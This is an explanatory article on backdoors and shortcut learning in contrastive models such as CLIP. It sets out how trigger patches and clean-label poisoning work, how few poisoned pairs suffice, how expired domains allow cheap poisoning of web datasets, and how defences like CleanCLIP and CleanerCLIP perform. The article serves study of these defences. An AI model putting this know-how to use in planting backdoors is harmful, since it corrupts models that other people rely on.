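# Shortcut learning and residual backdoors in contrastive representations

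## What contrastive learning and backdoors are

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to place matching items close together in a shared space and non-matching items far apart. It is the basis of CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 to connect images with text, and many later systems that handle both images and text build on CLIP. Because the training data come from the open web and nobody checks them by hand, such models can also learn associations that their developers never intended. A backdoor is an association of this kind in which a small visual pattern makes the model respond with a particular concept, whatever the rest of the picture shows. Several methods weaken a learned backdoor, and any effect of the pattern that remains afterward is called a residual backdoor.

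### Encoders, embeddings and the CLIP loss

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers. That vector is the input's embedding, and the set of possible vectors is the representation space. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

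$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product, u·v.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. In a batch of N image-caption pairs, each image forms a positive pair with its own caption and a negative pair with every other caption, which gives N positive pairs and N² − N negative ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion negative pairs at every step. No human judges these negatives, so a caption that happens to describe another image in the batch well still counts as wrong for that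 image.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, a paper on repairing poisoned models, write the loss (the number that training tries to make small) in a form close to this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

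Here I_j and T_j are the embeddings of the j-th image and the j-th caption, the angle brackets stand for the dot product, and N is the number of pairs in the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the encoders. The fraction in the sum over j is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image j, out of all N captions in the batch. The fraction in the sum over k is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption k, out of all N images.

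A model that cannot tell the captions apart gives each a probability of 1/N, so the loss is log N, or about 10.4 for CLIP's batch size. The loss approaches zero as the similarity of the matching pairs rises above that of the rest. The temperature τ determines how large this gap needs to be. At the starting value of 0.07, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability. Radford and colleagues let τ fall as low as 0.01, where the same gap makes the probability about 22,000 times as high.

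After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. The image encoder does the same with the picture, and CLIP picks the category whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. If a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog caption and 0.15 with the banana caption, CLIP labels it "dog". The words around the label help a little because web captions are usually sentences. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy without training on any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

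People also use the image encoder by itself. They keep it unchanged and train a small linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its embeddings. Either way, most of the processing happens in the encoder, and a fault there can affect anything built on it.

### Contrastive learning on images alone

Contrastive learning can also work without captions. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presented SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images. SimCLR makes two altered views of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and these two views form a positive pair. A batch of N images gives 2N views, and for any positive pair the other 2(N − 1) views serve as negatives. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second view in place of the caption.

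CLIP's loss and a unimodal self-supervised loss such as SimCLR's lead an encoder to disregard different things. Under CLIP's loss, photographs of different bananas tend to end up near each other because their captions are alike. SimCLR's loss uses no text and only requires an image to stay near an altered copy of itself. An encoder trained this way cannot do zero-shot classification and needs an added classifier trained on labelled examples. This matters for backdoors because a trigger that stands for "banana" links a picture to a word, and Bansal and colleagues later used the unimodal loss to try to loosen that link.

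SimCLR also provides an example of shortcut learning. When cropping is the only alteration, two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that a network can match the crops by colour and learn little about what is in the picture. Their results fit this conjecture, though only indirectly. Increasing the colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength raised a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the same change made networks trained with labels slightly worse.

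### Shortcuts, backdoors and the banana patch

A feature like the colour mix is a shortcut because it lowers the training loss without carrying the meaning that the model is supposed to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples. One network recognised cows well on grass but not elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Both rules worked on new data from the same source as the training data, which is how the paper separates shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule already fails on such data, while a shortcut fails only when conditions change, so an ordinary test score doesn't reveal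 it.

A backdoor is a shortcut that a model follows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The concept the model then responds with is called the target. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets* with a classifier for US street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it bore a particular sticker. On signs without the sticker, the backdoor reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

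In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the trigger is a small square patch and the target is "banana". Some training images carry the patch and have captions about bananas. A model trained on them places any image with the patch near the caption "a photo of a banana", so it classifies a dog with the patch in one corner as a banana. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without the trigger. Bansal and colleagues put the patch into 1,500 of about 3 million training pairs and measured an ASR of 99.94% on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 19.06%. Clean accuracy is low because models trained on 3 million pairs are much weaker than the original CLIP, not because of the attack. Nearly all experiments on poisoning CLIP use datasets of about this size because training is expensive.

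In the plain version of the attack, a person could spot the bad pairs because, for example, an image of a dog has a caption about a banana. Clean-label poisoning puts the trigger only on images whose captions already name the target, so every pair looks correct.

### What the attacker can do

Gu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who trains the network for the victim or offers a tampered one for download. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defined a much weaker attacker, who adds a few samples to the training data and never has access to the learning system. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) extended this weaker attacker to models like CLIP, where the assumption is plausible because anyone can put images on the web and developers collect them by the million. Their attacker can contribute a few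 web pages' worth of data but does not control training or how the finished model is used.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender is a developer who fully controls training but does not know the trigger, the target, how many training pairs are poisoned, or which ones.

### How little data it takes

Carlini and Terzis's main result is that backdooring a contrastive model takes very little poisoned data. They used Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of 3 million captioned web images, and a trigger patch that covered about 0.5% of the image area. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the zero-shot classifier assigned the target label to about 50% of triggered images. None of their poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy. Attacks on supervised classifiers need far more poisoned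 data. Carlini and Terzis put the average at 1% of the training data for clean-label attacks, and Huang and colleagues give a general range of 1% to 10%. The gap is a factor of a hundred or more, though the comparison is loose because the datasets and attacks differ.

Later experiments agree on the order of magnitude and disagree on the details:

| Experiment | Type of poisoning | Image encoder | Share of data | ASR |
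|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Patch, target captions | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | about 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Patch, target captions | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Patch, target captions | ResNet-50 | 0.05% | 99.94% |
| Huang and colleagues | Patch, target captions | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Clean-label | ResNet-50 | 0.05% | 83.58% |
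| Huang and colleagues | Clean-label | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Clean-label | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19.0% |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design. Attack success rates range from 50% to 100% at the same poisoning rate, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. The clean-label rows are more informative because the amount of poisoning that nearly always works on one encoder mostly fails on the other.

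Percentages may also be the wrong unit for measuring how much poisoned data an attack needs. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. The backdoor was about equally strong at every size, as measured by a proxy for attack success. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong in datasets of up to a million pairs and weakened beyond that, which suggests a threshold in the number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, and the number of malicious documents an attack required hardly changed. Neither study directly tests whether the same is true of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million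 pairs. If it is, then poisoning 0.01% of those pairs, or 40,000, is far more than an attacker would need.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could cheaply get bad images into such a dataset. The big public datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one decides what later downloaders receive. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain roughly 400 and 700 million pairs. (Huang and colleagues misquote the price as $10.) On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

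The researchers did not poison any public data, and they found no signs in Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M that anyone else had used the method. The one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. In their own trial, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, which made the resulting model misread one chosen picture in 60% of cases. This attack targeted a single image, whereas a backdoor patch works on any image, so the trial supports the threat of a web-scale backdoor but does not fully demonstrate it. Because the buyer of a domain controls the image but cannot change the caption, a developer cannot assume that a false caption will reveal the attack.

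Defenders can work on the image-caption pairs, or they can constrain where the encoder places an image whatever its caption. Once training is over, the association between patch and banana is in the encoder's weights, so the model no longer needs the pairs. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) argue that such backdoors are in the representation space and therefore persist through fine-tuning and into anything built on the encoder. Older evidence is more mixed. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. But Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier and fail in a linear probe on the same encoder, and they left the reason open. A low ASR in one use of a model may therefore be weak evidence about whether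 the encoder is backdoored. It is also unclear whether dealing with the bad pairs removes the learned rule.

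## How a contrastive loss learns a trigger

CLIP's loss depends only on the similarities between embeddings, so the encoders can lower it with any feature that helps match an image to its caption, even one unrelated to what the image shows. From ordinary training data, they can learn to match curved yellow fruit with the word "banana". If an attacker adds images that contain a small patch and have captions with the word "banana", the encoders can learn to match the patch with that word too.

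### Why any shared feature will do

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, rewrote SimCLR's loss as the sum of two terms:

$$\tau\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})+\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\right)$$

Here z_i is the embedding of one view of an image, z_i^+ is the embedding of the other view, sim is cosine similarity, n is the batch size, and k runs over all the other views in the batch. The first term gets smaller as the two views of an image move together, and the second as the embeddings spread out.

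A feature helps with the first term if both sides of a pair have it, and with the second if it varies from pair to pair. Neither term depends on what the feature means. CLIP's loss splits in the same way, but its pairs consist of an image and a caption, which cannot literally share a feature, so it is enough for a feature of one to correspond regularly to a feature of the other. If the caption contains "banana" whenever the image contains the patch, the two encoders only have to learn to map the patch and the word to the same direction in the embedding space.

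### A poisoned pair in numbers

Suppose a batch holds four image-caption pairs and the temperature is 0.1. In the poisoned pair, the image shows a dog with the patch and the caption is "a photo of a banana". At the start, this image has a similarity of 0.1 to all four captions, so the model gives each a probability of 1/4. The image-to-text half of the loss for this pair is ln 4, or about 1.39.

The dog is no help in lowering it, because elsewhere in the training data dogs go with captions about dogs. The patch is. If the image encoder learns to place images with the patch near the banana caption, so that the similarity to that caption rises to 0.9 while the other three stay at 0.1, the loss falls to

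$$-\ln\frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+3e^{1}}\approx 0.001$$

By contrast, the encoders may already have learned something about an ordinary pair. If a photograph of a beach has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the others, for example, its loss is only 0.34, so there is less to gain from improving it further.

Training adjusts the encoders according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a similarity changes. A lemma in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun et al., 2021) implies that the gradient for the correct match has size (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct caption.

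| Pair | Similarity to own caption | Similarity to each other caption | p | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before the patch is learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Poisoned, after the patch is learned | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gradient for the poisoned pair is about 2.6 times as large as for the ordinary one, and a lower temperature makes the difference far greater. At 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allows, the same starting similarities give a gradient of 75 for the poisoned pair and less than a millionth for the ordinary one. Using only four captions exaggerates this difference, since a real batch has thousands, and some of the wrong ones are nearly right. A real encoder also can't change one similarity without affecting others. But the loss still concentrates on pairs that the model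 gets wrong, including images with false captions.

The rarity of poisoned pairs does little to protect the model. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 passes over the data in batches of 128. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million, about one batch in 16 contains a poisoned pair and hardly any contains two, so the patch nearly always picks out a single caption in the batch. The patch also looks much the same every time, while real bananas differ in number, colour and setting. Even 75 poisoned pairs, which appeared 4,800 times in total during training, produced an ASR of 95.26%.

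Clean-label poisoning should give the trigger less of an advantage, because a picture that really shows a banana starts out more like the ordinary pair in the table. The lower ASR of Bansal and colleagues' clean-label attack fits this. Stronger evidence comes from a variant with a unimodal self-supervised loss added during training on the poisoned data, which reduced the ASR of the patch to 0.01% with correct captions but only to 90.72% with false ones. The added loss may have helped the encoder learn what bananas look like, so that the patch was no longer needed to match images with correct captions. With false captions, the patch would still have been the only consistent way to make the match.

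### Feature suppression

Once the patch has brought the loss on a poisoned pair down to 0.001, the gradient for that pair is almost zero, so training on it does little to make the encoder represent the dog. This is feature suppression, in which a model uses only some of the features that would help it and ignores the others. Under Robinson and colleagues' formal definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For example, it suppresses shape if the embeddings of circles and squares have the same distribution, and distinguishes shape if the two sets of embeddings never overlap.

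Chen, Luo and Li had observed the effect the year before, in datasets where they could control the competing features. In one dataset, every image contained two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged the other in steps from 20 to 80 pixels. They trained an encoder with SimCLR and then used linear probes to test how well its embeddings captured a digit of each size:

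| Width of the second digit | Accuracy on the 20-pixel digit, SimCLR (τ = 0.2) | Same, SimCLR (τ = 0.05) | Same, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scores about 17% on the small digit, so the encoder had learned almost nothing about it at the higher temperature. Accuracy on the large digit stayed near 99%. The small digit was as visible as before, but learning it was no longer necessary because the large digit was enough to tell the images apart.

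Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image in extra channels that the alterations left untouched, so both views of an image carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size didn't prevent this.

The researchers attribute the effect to the spreading term of the loss, which saturates. About log₂N bits are enough to give each of N items its own number, so 15 bits cover a batch of 32,768, the size that CLIP used. Beyond that point, learning another feature reduces the term by almost nothing. They estimate that a batch would need more than a billion images to leave room for 30 bits. They concede that their datasets are not fully realistic, and the random numbers in particular are unlike anything in a web photograph.

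One might hope that longer or better training would make an encoder pick up the ignored features in the end. Robinson and colleagues show that it need not. They consider the loss as the number of negatives goes to infinity, where, up to a constant, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{mean of }\lVert z-z^{+}\rVert^{2}}{2\tau}\;+\;\text{mean over }z\text{ of }\log\left(\text{mean over }z^{-}\text{ of }\exp\frac{z\cdot z^{-}}{\tau}\right)$$

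Here z and z⁺ are the embeddings of two views of one image, and z⁻ is the embedding of a view of a random image. The proof assumes that the features are independent of each other and that the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation space. Under these assumptions, an encoder can minimise the loss by outputting only the value of one feature, such as colour. Two views of an image have the same colour, so the first term is zero. The colours are evenly spread, so the second term is as small as it can be. This encoder suppresses shape, but an encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same minimum.

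The result shows that some of the best solutions are encoders that suppress features, but not that training will find one. To test this, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Encoders with a lower loss were better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. They trained seven more encoders on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, and those with a lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that an encoder is learning what its developer wants.

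At a high temperature the encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly, and at a low temperature the reverse. A second proposition in the paper explains why. If the correct match and all the wrong candidates share a feature, that feature can't help to tell them apart, and any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses it. Harder negatives therefore force the encoder to learn new features but suppress ones it relied on before. To avoid this trade-off, the paper proposes perturbing the embeddings during training.

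These experiments all used images alone. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) studied image-text training by adding artificial shortcuts to both images and captions. When each image had a unique shortcut shared with its captions, VSE++, a model trained from scratch to match images with captions, learned the shortcuts and none of the other information the task required. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) suggests that the published CLIP shows the same effect, since other researchers had found images with different meanings unreasonably close together in its representation space. This evidence is suggestive but does not test for the effect.

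A backdoor trigger suppresses ordinary features only in images that carry it. The trigger is either present or absent, and that one bit can't separate millions of pairs. The encoder still needs ordinary features for all the images without the patch, which is why clean accuracy hardly drops. In images with the patch, the suppression can be severe. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, these images formed their own cluster, far from the same images without the patch.

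### How the trigger mixes with the target class

A classifier trained with labels can reach a similar ASR to a contrastive model but learn the trigger differently. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They poisoned 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then trained the same kind of network either with labels or with SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL, which use only images. In their main comparison, the trigger changed the image's frequency spectrum and appeared only on images of the target class.

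In supervised training, the loss fell much sooner on poisoned images than on clean ones, in some cases reaching zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same pace. Li and colleagues measured the share of poisoned images among the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images in the representation space, which they call the entanglement ratio. In supervised training, poisoned images were no more common among these neighbours than images of any unrelated class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as clean images of the target class.

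The most informative experiment varied the strength of the trigger. In the supervised models, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to about 100% as the trigger got stronger and stayed there. In the contrastive models, it rose and then collapsed. With SimCLR and a patch trigger, the ASR was 10% for the smallest patch, 57% for a larger one, and almost zero for even larger patches.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the trigger becomes linked to the target class. A label ties the two together directly, so a supervised network can ignore everything else in a poisoned image. Without labels, the ordinary content of the poisoned images has to keep them near the target class while the trigger draws them together. If the trigger is too faint, nothing groups the images. If it is too strong, the encoder places them by the trigger alone and suppresses the features that connect them to the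 class. The attack's collapse under a strong trigger would be hard to explain if the encoder learned the trigger and the class separately.

Several defences designed for supervised classifiers assume exactly that separation. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training images whose loss falls unusually early. SCAn, a statistical test, looks for two distinct groups within one class. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images leave inactive, on the assumption that the trigger uses them. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to one class and raises an alarm if some class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest. On CIFAR-10, with the spectral trigger, they performed as follows:

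| Defence | Measure | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poisoned images found when it flags 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn | Poisoned images found at a 1% false-alarm rate | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| Fine-pruning | Effect of removing neurons | ASR reaches 0 after about 240 | ASR falls only as fast as clean accuracy |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index (alarm at 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |

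Two more defences failed on the contrastive models. Activation clustering, which also looks for a split within a class, rated other classes as more suspicious than the true target. STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, caught 1.1% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is no better than chance.

Entanglement doesn't explain all of these results. Neural Cleanse stayed below its alarm threshold on the supervised model too, so the spectral trigger evades it in both cases. With a patch as the trigger, it did separate the supervised and contrastive models (4.57 against 1.09). SCAn shows the opposite pattern, with a much smaller gap for the patch than for the spectral trigger. With the patch, it found 71.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised case and 63.3% in the contrastive one. Anti-Backdoor Learning and fine-pruning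 fail most clearly, and they are also the defences that depend most directly on the network representing the trigger and the class separately.

Although triggered images lay among those of the target class, they were packed much more tightly than the clean images of any class. Li and colleagues used this difference to filter the training data by density. One setting removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and a model retrained on the rest had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.3%. A more conservative setting left about 100 poisoned images in the data, and the ASR after retraining was 43.8%. Pruning the network's most sensitive channels, which requires no data, brought the ASR to 14.3% with a clean accuracy of 80.4%.

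These results concern encoders trained on images alone, and Li and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work. CLIP probably falls between these encoders and supervised classifiers, because a false caption acts much like a false label. When Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to CLIP, it detected 64.66% of 1,500 poisoned pairs with a patch and false captions, but only 3 of 1,500 in the clean-label case. The 64.66% detection rate is well above what Li and colleagues obtained but still too low to help. It leaves about 530 poisoned pairs in the data, when 75 were enough for an ASR of 95%, and the ASR after this defence was 99.89%.

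### Backdoors without captions

An encoder trained only on images, without labels or captions, can learn to link a trigger to a target class from images that contain both. SimCLR compares two random crops of the same image, and one may show the trigger while the other shows an object of the target class, such as a dog. The encoder then learns to place the trigger and the dog near each other in the embedding space. When a user later trains a classifier on the embeddings of correctly labelled dog images, it learns to label that region "dog", including the part where the trigger lies.

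This explains how a trigger gets close to the target, but a triggered image contains other things as well. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, split the embedding v of a triggered image into a part along the direction of the target class, with length α, and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity to the target is then

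$$\cos=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^{2}+\|v_{\perp}\|^{2}}}$$

The encoder can raise the similarity by increasing α or by shrinking the remainder, which holds the evidence for whatever else is in the picture. With α = 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises it to 0.83 without changing α. Earlier attacks relied only on increasing α, so a picture of a panda with a trigger could still be classified as a panda. The 2025 attack also shrinks the remainder, which amounts to deliberate feature suppression.

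With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the new attack's ASR on a 100-class subset of ImageNet ranged from 64.8% with SimCLR to 97.1% with SimSiam, a related method. The simplest earlier attack, which puts the trigger on images of the target class, reached 33.9% to 70.2% across the same four methods. An attacker who controls the whole training process gets about 94% to 98%, so in the best case poisoning alone now comes close. With BYOL, though, an older attack did better than the new one, at 77.6% against 71.4%.

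Chen, Gui and colleagues also tested the cropping explanation fairly directly, by training without random cropping. The ASR dropped from 82.3% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy also dropped, from 66.1% to 36.1%. Developers can't simply turn off cropping, because the model learns most of what is useful from the same pairs of crops that it learns the trigger from.

They applied the idea to CLIP by replacing the second crop with a caption. With 250 poisoned pairs in a training set of 50,000, the attack success rate was 100% when the images did not show the target and 87.1% when they did. (The paper gives the poisoned share as 0.05%, but 250 in 50,000 is 0.5%.) Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between false and correct captions in a dataset 60 times as large, so the gap is less likely to be an accident of one experiment.

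This kind of backdoor can also persist when the encoder is reused for a different task. Li and colleagues poisoned an encoder during training on CIFAR-100, then trained a classifier on top of it for CIFAR-10. With a SimCLR encoder, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. The original target class was not in CIFAR-10, so the classifier assigned triggered images to the closest available class, and most ended up in the same wrong one. Accuracy fell nearly as much with an encoder trained on labels, so this persistence is not specific to contrastive learning.

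### Planted triggers and accidental shortcuts

A contrastive loss treats a planted patch the same way as the metal token on a hospital's X-rays. Both are easy to detect and correlate with something in the other half of the pair, so learning either one lowers the loss. No term in the formula depends on how the feature got into the data. If a photographer's logo happened to appear mostly on pictures of bananas, CLIP would learn the same rule from it as from an attacker's patch, provided the logo was as regular and as easy to see.

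Accidental shortcuts rarely hold without exception. Cows often stand on grass, but some stand on beaches, and plenty of grass has no cow on it. The shortcut raises the loss on each of these exceptions, so training also pushes the encoder to learn what cows look like. An attacker can make the trigger occur only with the target, so that relying on it doesn't raise the loss on any training pair. This probably explains much of why a small patch can override the rest of an image, whereas a grassy background usually only makes a cow prediction more likely.

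Shortcut features and triggers also differ in how common they are. The colour mix or the large digit is present in every image, so relying on it impairs the representation everywhere, and a probe for the neglected feature reveals the damage. A trigger may occur in 0.0025% of the training pairs and in none of the test images, in which case the developer can't detect it with ordinary test images, however many they use.

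The encoder learns the feature the same way whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident. But a planted feature can be harder to find and remove, because the attacker can anticipate how developers will search for it and, for instance, poison only pairs with correct captions.

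## Pair-level and representation-level defences

In their January 2026 survey, Kuniyilh and Machacy argue that a backdoor might outlast CleanCLIP, the repair method of Bansal and colleagues, because the method works mainly at the level of image-caption pairs and "does not explicitly address representation-level shortcut learning". Some backdoor behaviour may therefore remain. They say a later method, CleanerCLIP, removes the cause by working on the representation. The argument is plausible, since the learned rule is in the encoder, but neither method works in the way they describe.

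### CleanCLIP in the survey and in the original

According to Kuniyilh and Machacy, CleanCLIP operates during pretraining on the large web dataset. It supposedly flags pairs whose image and caption embeddings are unusually similar and gives them less weight in the loss, on the theory that training binds a trigger very tightly to its target.

Bansal and colleagues' method does neither. They start with a model that already has the backdoor and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on 100,000 pairs that they take to be clean. They don't search these pairs for poison. The loss is

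$$w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}$$

where w₁ and w₂ are weights, and L_uni is a unimodal self-supervised loss on images and captions separately. L_uni takes no account of which caption belongs to which image, so it constrains the representation directly.

The unimodal loss also weakens the backdoor. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone left the patch's ASR at 99.8%, and adding the unimodal loss reduced it to 10.46%. Bansal and colleagues also trained linear probes, which use no captions. The ASR was 89.81% on the poisoned encoder and 3.73% after CleanCLIP, so the image embeddings themselves must have changed.

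The survey by Kuniyilh and Machacy credits CleanCLIP with a method close to one that its developers tried separately and found ineffective. In an appendix to the CleanCLIP paper, Bansal and colleagues report that the similarity between image and caption rises faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones, and that they tried to use this to find the poisoned pairs during pretraining. In one test, with 1,000 poisoned pairs among 1.5 million, they flagged the 5,000 most similar pairs at the eighth pass over the data and added a loss term that pushes flagged images and captions apart. They caught 368 of the poisoned pairs, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still 98.53%. With a trigger that slightly warps the image, they caught 168, and the ASR was 99.35%. They also tried flagging pairs at different passes and found none that worked in every setting.

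The mistake matters in practice because Kuniyilh and Machacy recommend CleanCLIP as a first line of defence that fits easily into ordinary CLIP training. When Bansal and colleagues used their combined loss during pretraining on poisoned data, it stopped only the clean-label attack. With a trigger of faint noise over the whole image, for example, the attack success rate was still 99.16%. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, warn that using the combined loss during pretraining can even strengthen a backdoor. They argue that the unimodal loss clusters the triggered images, so CLIP's loss can more easily associate the cluster with the target captions.

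### CleanerCLIP in the survey and in the original

Kuniyilh and Machacy also classify CleanerCLIP as a pretraining defence. They say it splits embeddings into semantic attributes, looks for dimensions with abnormally strong correlations and builds counterexamples for suspicious samples.

The method that Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, present is another way to fine-tune on clean data. They choose captions at random and parse the words of each caption, not its embedding. From each one they make a shortened version that is still true and a false version with a different adjective, verb or noun. For "a black dog chases a red ball", the false version might be "a black dog chases a red car". An extra loss term, L_p–n, then pulls the image towards the true version and away from the false one. The full loss is

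$$\alpha\left(w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}\right)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{p\text{–}n}$$

with α and β as further weights. The part in brackets is CleanCLIP's loss. The new term compares images with captions, so what CleanerCLIP adds is pair-level, and its only constraint that disregards the pairing is the one it takes over from CleanCLIP. Kuniyilh and Machacy's labels are close to the reverse of the truth. They also suggest that future defences might combine the strengths of the two methods, but CleanerCLIP already includes all of CleanCLIP.

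They also get smaller details wrong. They rate CleanerCLIP's compute requirements as moderate to high, but Xun and colleagues alter only 1,000 to 3,000 of the 500,000 captions per pass. They describe its effect on clean accuracy as minimal or slightly positive. In Xun and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell from about 59% to between 51% and 55%, and CleanCLIP lowered it by nearly the same amount.

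CleanerCLIP's pair-level addition made the biggest difference against BadCLIP, the hardest attack. BadCLIP optimises its trigger so that the features of triggered images fall among the target's genuine features instead of forming their own cluster. Its attack success rate was 69.87% after CleanCLIP and 17.85% after CleanerCLIP. The pair-level part of a defence can therefore contribute more than the representation-level constraint.

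Xun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the altered captions disrupting the link between the trigger and the target text. If they are right, some of the improvement may come from changes in the text encoder, while the image encoder still shifts the embeddings of triggered images much as before. Their linear-probe results don't settle this, because they include accuracy on clean images but not ASR.

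### What remains of the claim

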